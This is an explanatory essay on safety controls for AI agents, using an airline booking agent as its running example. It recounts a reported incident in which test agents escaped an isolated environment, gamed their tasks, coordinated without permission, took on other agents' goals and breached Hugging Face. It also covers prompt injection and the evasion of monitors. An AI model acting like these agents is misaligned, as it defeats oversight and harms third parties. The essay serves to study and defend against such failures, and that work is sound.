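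People can easily mistake a change of harness for a change of model. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. A single score can't show how much the model and the harness each contributed.

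The harness with the higher scores also leaves less for an outsider to inspect. ARC Prize describes the preserved reasoning as opaque and could not read it. An airline that used these features might get a more capable agent, but its own logs would no longer contain everything that influenced a tool call. An investigator would therefore have less evidence of why the agent changed a Basic fare.

### What a test of the model alone can miss

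A capability test in a basic harness may underestimate what the model can do elsewhere. Someone who saw only Sol's 7.8% might conclude that the model can't learn unfamiliar systems, even though a customer could get much better results by changing two settings. This is a serious problem if the test is meant to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

A high score shows that an agent can reach a goal, but not whether it will respect restrictions on how to reach it. ARC Prize notes that its games have deterministic, closed-ended rules and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. An agent that is good at finding short routes through a puzzle may also be good at finding a way around the fare rule. The score also doesn't show which tools and permissions a company will later give the agent.

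Testing the complete system avoids these problems but takes more work. With three model versions, two harnesses and four system prompts, the airline would have 24 combinations to test. Testing the model alone can still rule out poor candidates. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep red teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm, as an early warning of what attackers can do. They don't think it can certify that a model is safe from misuse, because they believe every model can be misused.

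### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents got out, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly trying to cheat by finding the answers to their tasks. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company had never intended to release.

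OpenAI concluded that this was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

OpenAI identified four kinds of behaviour that contributed:

- The agents sought high scores by unintended means.
- They persisted with tasks that seemed impossible.
- They communicated with one another without permission.
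- They adopted goals from other agents.

Over one training run, the model tried more often to probe the limits of the tools and the surrounding infrastructure, and the training then reinforced this behavior.

The tests also made the behaviour more likely. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. Many agents continued after they had found the right answer, because the published grading code also checked how an agent had found it. OpenAI's internal version did not include that check, so the agents gained nothing from the extra effort.

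OpenAI ran these tests without the protections it uses for customers and without the monitors that read agents' written reasoning. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

People also missed chances to intervene. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. According to CyberScoop, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the run continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings.

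Some parts did fail in this incident, so it was not a pure example of the kind of accident Leveson describes. The isolated environment contained unknown software flaws, and the agents went far beyond their tasks. But the outcome also depended on how the parts fitted together. A working monitor, a faster response to the early warnings or an acceptable way to give up on an impossible task might have prevented or limited the breach.

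The incident is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise. Some agents wrote that the outside systems were probably beyond the scope of their task and carried on anyway. These agents already had the relevant fact in their context, so supplying it would not have solved the problem.

### Does a capable model dominate the system?

One could conclude from this incident that the model's tendencies matter more than anything around it. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, thezvi argues that better infrastructure and safeguards won't be enough if models keep improving. He thinks developers need to fix the training that produces such behaviour, and that nobody knows how to do so.

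A good argument for this view is that a capable agent can search for weaknesses in its surroundings, whereas an ordinary component encounters them only by chance. As with prompt injection, repeated attempts can eventually get past a safeguard that stops nearly all of them. A more capable agent will also make better attempts, and agents that share their discoveries can build on each other's work. In its technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that assessing each weakness separately might not reveal.

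Some evidence suggests that changing the model can help. OpenAI used the incident to build a test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. The comparison isolates the effect of the model only if Astra also ran without those safeguards. OpenAI had also begun training its models against the behaviours seen in the incident, so success on this test may not carry over to different situations.

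But OpenAI also tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during these cybersecurity tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. The comparison doesn't show whether the harness or the prompt was responsible. An airline that rents the same model and writes its own harness and prompt can't assume it will get the same benefit.

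The agents' behaviour during the incident also varied with their circumstances. Some declined to join in and wrote that the activity was unethical. One paused over whether an action was authorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Most of the activity came from agents that used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning. A model's "disposition" is therefore better understood as a set of probabilities that depend on context and settings than as a fixed trait.

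The more freedom a system gives the model, the more the system's behavior depends on the model. With only the narrow flight-change tool, even a badly behaved model can do little damage. With a command line and internet access, the model's tendency to stay within its task matters far more. A narrow set of tools becomes more valuable as models become more capable, provided the agent can't get around it.

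Other changes to the system can make the model less likely to look for a forbidden route. OpenAI now rewards its models in training for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The airline can't retrain a rented model, but it can add a tool that passes the conversation to a clerk. When a customer insists on changing an expired Basic fare, the agent can then transfer them instead of breaking the rule.

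## What deterministic checks around the model can and cannot guarantee

A tool that passes difficult customers to a clerk makes a forbidden flight change less likely, but only a gate that checks the call in code before it runs can rule the change out. How much a gate can guarantee depends on the rule, the data it can read and whether there are other ways to take the same action.

### The fare rule as a gate

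Suppose the model outputs a call that moves booking K7Q2 to Saturday's 11:40 flight. Without a gate, the harness would simply run the call. With one, the harness first passes the call to this code:

```
if call.tool == "change_flight":
    booking = database.read(call.reference)
    if booking.fare or booking.purchased_at is missing:
        block: "booking record incomplete"
    if booking.fare == "BASIC" and now - booking.purchased_at > 24 hours:
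        block: "Basic fare, change period over"
allow
```

If the gate allows the call, the harness runs it. If the gate blocks the call, the database stays unchanged, and the harness adds the reason to the context so the model can choose another step.

The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let π(a | c) be the probability that the model proposes call a in context c. Let g(a, d) be 1 if the gate allows that call when the database is in state d, and 0 if it blocks it. The probability that the model proposes the call and the harness runs it is

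π(a | c) · g(a, d)

For a Basic fare bought 30 hours ago, g is 0, so the product is 0 whatever the model does. A customer's plea about a funeral, a prompt injection or a new model version can change π but not g. An engineer can therefore verify the rule by reading a few lines of code, without knowing the model's weights.

The gate guarantees only that this call won't run. The agent may still tell the customer that the flight has changed, or give up on a request it could have met in a permitted way.

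### Three conditions for the guarantee

Every route to the action has to pass through the gate. If the agent can cancel the booking and make a new one, or change the record from a command line, a check on the flight-change tool isn't enough. The airline can close most such routes by allowing only the gated tool to change flights in the database. Even then, the separation between the agent and the database depends on software that may have flaws, as the isolated environment in the July 2026 incident did.

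The gate also needs access to the facts its rule depends on. The fare gate reads the purchase time from the database, so a customer's false claim about it has no effect. Without the relevant fact, a gate can't judge an action any better than the model can. In the office tests by Wu and Gong, a checker with access to the hidden facts judged 93.0% of runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that used only content.

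Finally, the gate has to be correct. A gate with a mistyped time limit will enforce the wrong rule every time. A gate can also make a decision based on old data if another process changes the record after the gate reads it but before the harness runs the call. Engineers can prevent this by putting the check and the call's update in a single database transaction.

### The reference monitor

These conditions are much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. It assumes that a malicious user could write and run any program on the machine. Similarly, a gate has to work for any tool call the model might output.

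The study proposed what engineers now call a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to reach protected data. It has to meet three requirements:

- It checks every attempt, without exception.
- Nobody it controls can tamper with it.
- It is small and simple enough for engineers to establish that it is correct.

An agent with command-line access could violate the tamper requirement by editing the gate's code or fare table, so the gate should run under an account that the agent can't use. The fare gate is small enough to meet the last requirement, but it wouldn't be if it relied on another language model's verdict.

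According to Anderson's report, adding protection to a system afterwards is unlikely to make it secure. An airline has this problem if it gives its agent a dozen powerful tools and later adds a check to one of them, because it must then find every other route to the same result. The report also doubted the value of "tiger teams", specialists who try to break into a system. Every team the panel knew of had succeeded, but the report argued that even if a team failed, the system's security would still be unknown.

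### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies*, published in 2000, asked what a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a violation. Such a monitor can't see the future or compare the run with other runs that might have happened. Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule only if the rule has three features:

- We can judge each run by itself.
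- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Rules of this kind are called safety properties. If a run σ breaks such a rule, there is some step i such that every run with the same first i steps also breaks it.

"Never refund more than the customer paid" is a safety property. If a customer paid €120 and has already received a €70 refund, another refund of €60 would bring the total to €130. The violation would occur at that call, so the gate can block it. The gate needs a record of earlier refunds because neither refund exceeds €120 by itself.

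A gate with memory can also stop upgrades from bypassing the fare rule. Schneider describes monitors as small state machines. One of his examples has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the program cannot send messages in the second. The airline's gate could likewise record whether a booking was ever a Basic fare and, if the airline wants, refuse changes even after an upgrade.

Duties are harder to enforce than prohibitions. "Every customer gets an answer within an hour" is a safety property, because any violation is visible when the hour ends. Without the deadline it wouldn't be one, since the agent could always answer later. But even with the deadline, blocking tool calls can't enforce the rule, because it can't produce an answer or stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory by distinguishing the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only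 observe. Some duties can be restated as prohibitions. For example, a gate can't make the agent look up a fare, but it can block every flight change without a prior look-up.

Rules about what others can learn fail for a different reason. Suppose the agent must not reveal whether a named person is on a flight. If it replies "I can't discuss other passengers" when the person is on board, and "there is no such passenger" otherwise, either reply gives the answer away. Inspecting the first reply alone can't show whether it reveals anything, because that depends on what the agent would have said if the person were not on board. A gate can enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking every reply about other passengers. Schneider warns that such a rule may also forbid acceptable behaviour. In the extreme case, a monitor that forbids everything prevents every violation but also stops all useful work.

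The rule "Do not mislead the customer" is even harder to enforce, because no code can reliably recognise a misleading message. Every sentence in a message may be true and still leave the customer wrongly believing that no refund is available. Whether that happens depends on what the customer already believed, which isn't in any database. A gate can enforce narrower rules, such as requiring any refund amount in a message to match the records. Preventing other misleading messages depends on the model or on people who review what it writes.

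### What gates changed in airline tests

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured the effect of gates on the airline tasks in *τ²-Bench*, where the tools carry out well-formed calls even if the policy forbids them. Without gates, GPT-4o mini attempted each of the 50 tasks five times and failed in 176 of the 250 runs. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error, which the paper calls a silent wrong state. An operator reading the log might see only successful calls and a confident final message.

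They then added four gates, which blocked cancellations that the policy forbade, baggage changes that broke its rules on fees or removal, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent hadn't read.

| Measure | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, success in 250 runs | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, success in 750 new runs | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, probability that five runs of a task all succeed | 8.0% | 26.0% |
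| GPT-5.2, success in 250 runs | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gates increased the number of completed tasks, although gates that make an agent safer would normally be expected to reduce it. A forbidden change left the database wrong, which failed the task, but an agent that was blocked from making the change could still find a permitted solution. The evidence for GPT-4o mini is good because the improvement was almost identical in the larger set of runs. The GPT-5.2 result has not been replicated, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

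Most of GPT-4o mini's improvement came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, and the smaller rise on the other tasks could be chance. The gates left most failures in place. If 78% of the 176 failures were silent, there were about 137 silent failures, but the gates added only 31 successful runs. A silent failure can occur without a forbidden call, because an agent that omits a required change also leaves the database wrong without an error.

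The gates also differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues audited these four gates and a fifth one for basic economy fares. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the call.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 |
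| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The cancellation gate accounted for almost all of the improvement. Only its removal lowered the success rate. Removing any other gate raised it by three to six points, though changes this small may be noise. A deterministic check can be as wrong as a model, and it will make the same mistake every time. The baggage gate, for example, was wrong in 40 of 42 cases.

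In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. A reminder of the rule might not have helped, because the model was wrong about the facts. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent never found a permitted solution and failed all five runs.

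If a gate crashed, the harness let the call through. Engineers call this failing open. It keeps a bug in a gate from blocking legitimate customers, but it also removes the guarantee whenever the gate crashes. A gate that fails closed would block the call instead, and the airline might accept some delays to flight changes in return for a guarantee that holds during a crash.

Reddy and colleagues also tested gates in two settings where they expected little benefit. In the retail domain of *τ²-Bench*, the tools already reject many forbidden actions. With gates, success on eight tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be chance, and they attribute it largely to a gate bug that blocked valid retries. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls in which bad calls usually return errors, the gate blocked nothing in 200 cases, and success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it. Gates therefore seem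 to help mainly where tools would otherwise carry out forbidden actions.

When a gate blocked a call, the agent received a message explaining why, and some of the improvement may come from that message. The researchers did not test whether a more emphatic prompt would have worked as well. They also wrote the gates from the same policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so the gates might do worse on new tasks.

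### How models respond to a blocked call

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, looked more closely at what happens after a block. They wrote rules about the order, number and arguments of tool calls, and gave seven models procedures that required between 2 and 50 calls. Each run received a compliance score, the weighted share of rules it satisfied. Each model did 360 runs in each of three settings:

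- With no enforcement, the researchers only scored the finished run.
- With "block-and-warn", the harness blocked a forbidden call and explained why, but allowed it if the model repeated it exactly.
- With "soft-block", the harness ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

The seven models had an average compliance score of 0.76 without enforcement, 0.85 with block-and-warn and 0.75 with soft-block. Block-and-warn helped five models, most of all DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rose from 0.60 to 0.87. The other two, which already complied well, did slightly worse. Soft-block was the worst setting for three models according to the paper's figures, although its text says four. Ending a run prevents further violations but also prevents the agent from completing the steps that the rules require.

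Encouragingly, the models rarely repeated a blocked call, even though a second attempt would have gone through. Most of them evidently did something else after the warning. But block-and-warn can't guarantee that a forbidden call is stopped, because it allows the second attempt, so the fare gate should block a forbidden change every time.

The test also favoured enforcement. Its rules came from a correct solution to each task, whereas an airline rarely knows the right sequence of steps in advance. The tools only did arithmetic, so stopping halfway had no consequences. If a harness stops an agent that has cancelled a customer's old flight but not yet booked the new one, the customer has no seat.

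### Checking the plan before the first call

A gate inspects calls one at a time, but code can also inspect a plan before the agent makes any calls. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested this on two tasks, estimating losses on a set of loans and classifying the clauses of a contract. Each task had four steps in a fixed order, and the harness allowed exactly one tool at each step. In another version, the model also had to submit its plan as a list of steps and tools, and the harness rejected any plan that didn't match the permitted sequence.

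Dhage ran every combination 100 times and measured how many runs had exactly the same record as the most common one.

| Task and model | No harness | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

Only the plan check removed nearly all the variation. That variation was in the wording of the plan, such as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. The order of tools and the final results were already almost identical between successful runs. Once the harness checked the plan, it logged a standard version instead of the model's own words, so the differences disappeared from the record. The result shows that exact matches can mislead as a measure of reproducibility, but it is weak evidence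 that checking a plan makes an agent act more consistently.

The agent used 15% to 17% fewer tokens with the full harness than without one. Qwen finished 14% to 25% sooner, but Gemma took 41% to 47% longer, perhaps because it had to resubmit its plan more often. Success rates were already at least 97% and stayed about the same. The main drawback was reduced flexibility, since a fixed sequence with one tool per step is a workflow and can't handle a request that needs a different sequence.

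### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

A plan check is more useful against prompt injection if the system makes the plan before it reads anything an attacker could have written. CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, splits the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. The other extracts values from emails, web pages and similar material, but can't call tools. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the airline's rules before each tool call.

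Suppose a customer asks the booking agent to move her connecting flight to fit a new schedule from a partner airline. The plan might be to read the partner's notice, extract the arrival time, search for later flights and change the booking. If someone has hidden "refund every passenger" in the notice, the sentence can't add a refund to the plan and can at most corrupt the arrival time.

A false arrival time can still put the customer on the wrong flight. If the plan also took the booking reference from the notice, an attacker could choose whose flight the agent changes. If the system tracks where each value came from, a gate can prevent this, for example by accepting only booking references that come from the customer's login.

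*SPA* (2026) uses a similar separation for agents that keep information between requests. Its isolated model has no access to tools or the plan, and it must return results in a format the plan specifies. The plan can reuse stored results from earlier requests instead of calling a tool again.

These designs make it harder for the agent to adapt. If every Saturday flight is full, the program can handle that only if it already has a branch for it. And if the next step depends on instructions in a document, the system can't simply follow them, because it can't tell the customer's legitimate document from an attacker's. The revised CaMeL paper reports that its design completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and prompt injection attacks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That seems a reasonable trade-off for an agent that reads strangers' emails and can move money,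 but a poor one for an agent that only summarises emails.

An airline can go further and have code make most of the choices. In the email workflow described at the start, the model may mislabel an email and send the customer down the wrong branch, but the branch that changes flights still contains the fare check. Mandl and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model writes a program beforehand, engineers validate it, and the program then runs without a model. The airline then has the same kind of control as it has over its booking program, but loses the agent's flexibility.

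### Human approval as a fallible check

For rules that code can't decide, the airline can have a clerk approve the call. Coding tools combine approval with other limits. According to Mandl and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex requires approval for tool calls marked as destructive, and Claude Code doesn't automatically approve certain critical deletions. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can work more freely on a separate copy of the code, but it can't merge its own changes, so a person reviews the result instead of each action.

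A person may decide identical cases differently, so human approval can't provide the same guarantee as a correct gate. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 flight changes a day, and ten of them break a rule. If a clerk catches 90% of the bad proposals and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones, one forbidden change gets through each day and about 20 customers are refused a change they were entitled to. After hundreds of routine approvals, the clerk may start to approve almost everything, and if the clerk then catches only half of the bad proposals, five get through.

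Approval is also slow. At a minute each, 1,000 proposals take nearly 17 hours. If gates decide the clear cases and only 30 unusual ones reach the clerk, review takes half an hour at the same pace, so the clerk can spend longer on each case. The clerk should see the exact tool call and the booking record, because the model's summary may contain the mistake the clerk is supposed to catch.

The airline also has to decide which calls need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise that designers or operators make this decision, never the agent. Otherwise, an agent that misclassified a change as routine would also let it through without a check. The agencies recommend requiring approval for actions where errors would have serious consequences, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

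Some systems use a second model as the approver. The agencies recommend having a secondary agent check new tasks against policy and requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes. This is faster than human approval and can apply rules that code can't express. But the check is then probabilistic, as Mandl and colleagues note, and a document that misleads one model may also mislead the other.

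### Should operators assume unexpected behaviour?

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, published on 1 May 2026, concludes that until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

The best argument for this advice is that a gate covers only the violations somebody thought of. If a customer writes that Friday is impossible and the agent responds by cancelling the booking, the fare gate won't stop it. If the airline can restore cancelled bookings for an hour, staff can repair that mistake even though no rule covered it. A limit on cancellations per hour would contain the damage if the agent repeated the mistake, whatever the cause.

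The agencies' guidance contains scenarios and recommendations but no measurements, so it doesn't show how much harm these measures prevent. Containment also depends on software and settings that can be wrong. The measures have drawbacks too. Holding old seats for an hour delays their resale, and a strict limit on cancellations would block legitimate requests during a strike, when customers need them most. For repetitive tasks, the agencies suggest considering simpler alternatives to an agent, including eliminating low-value work.

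The advice is most convincing for actions that the airline can undo. If the agent sends a passenger list to a stranger, a rollback can't undo the disclosure. The airline has to prevent such harm beforehand, with a gate if code can check the rule, and otherwise by not giving the agent access to the list.
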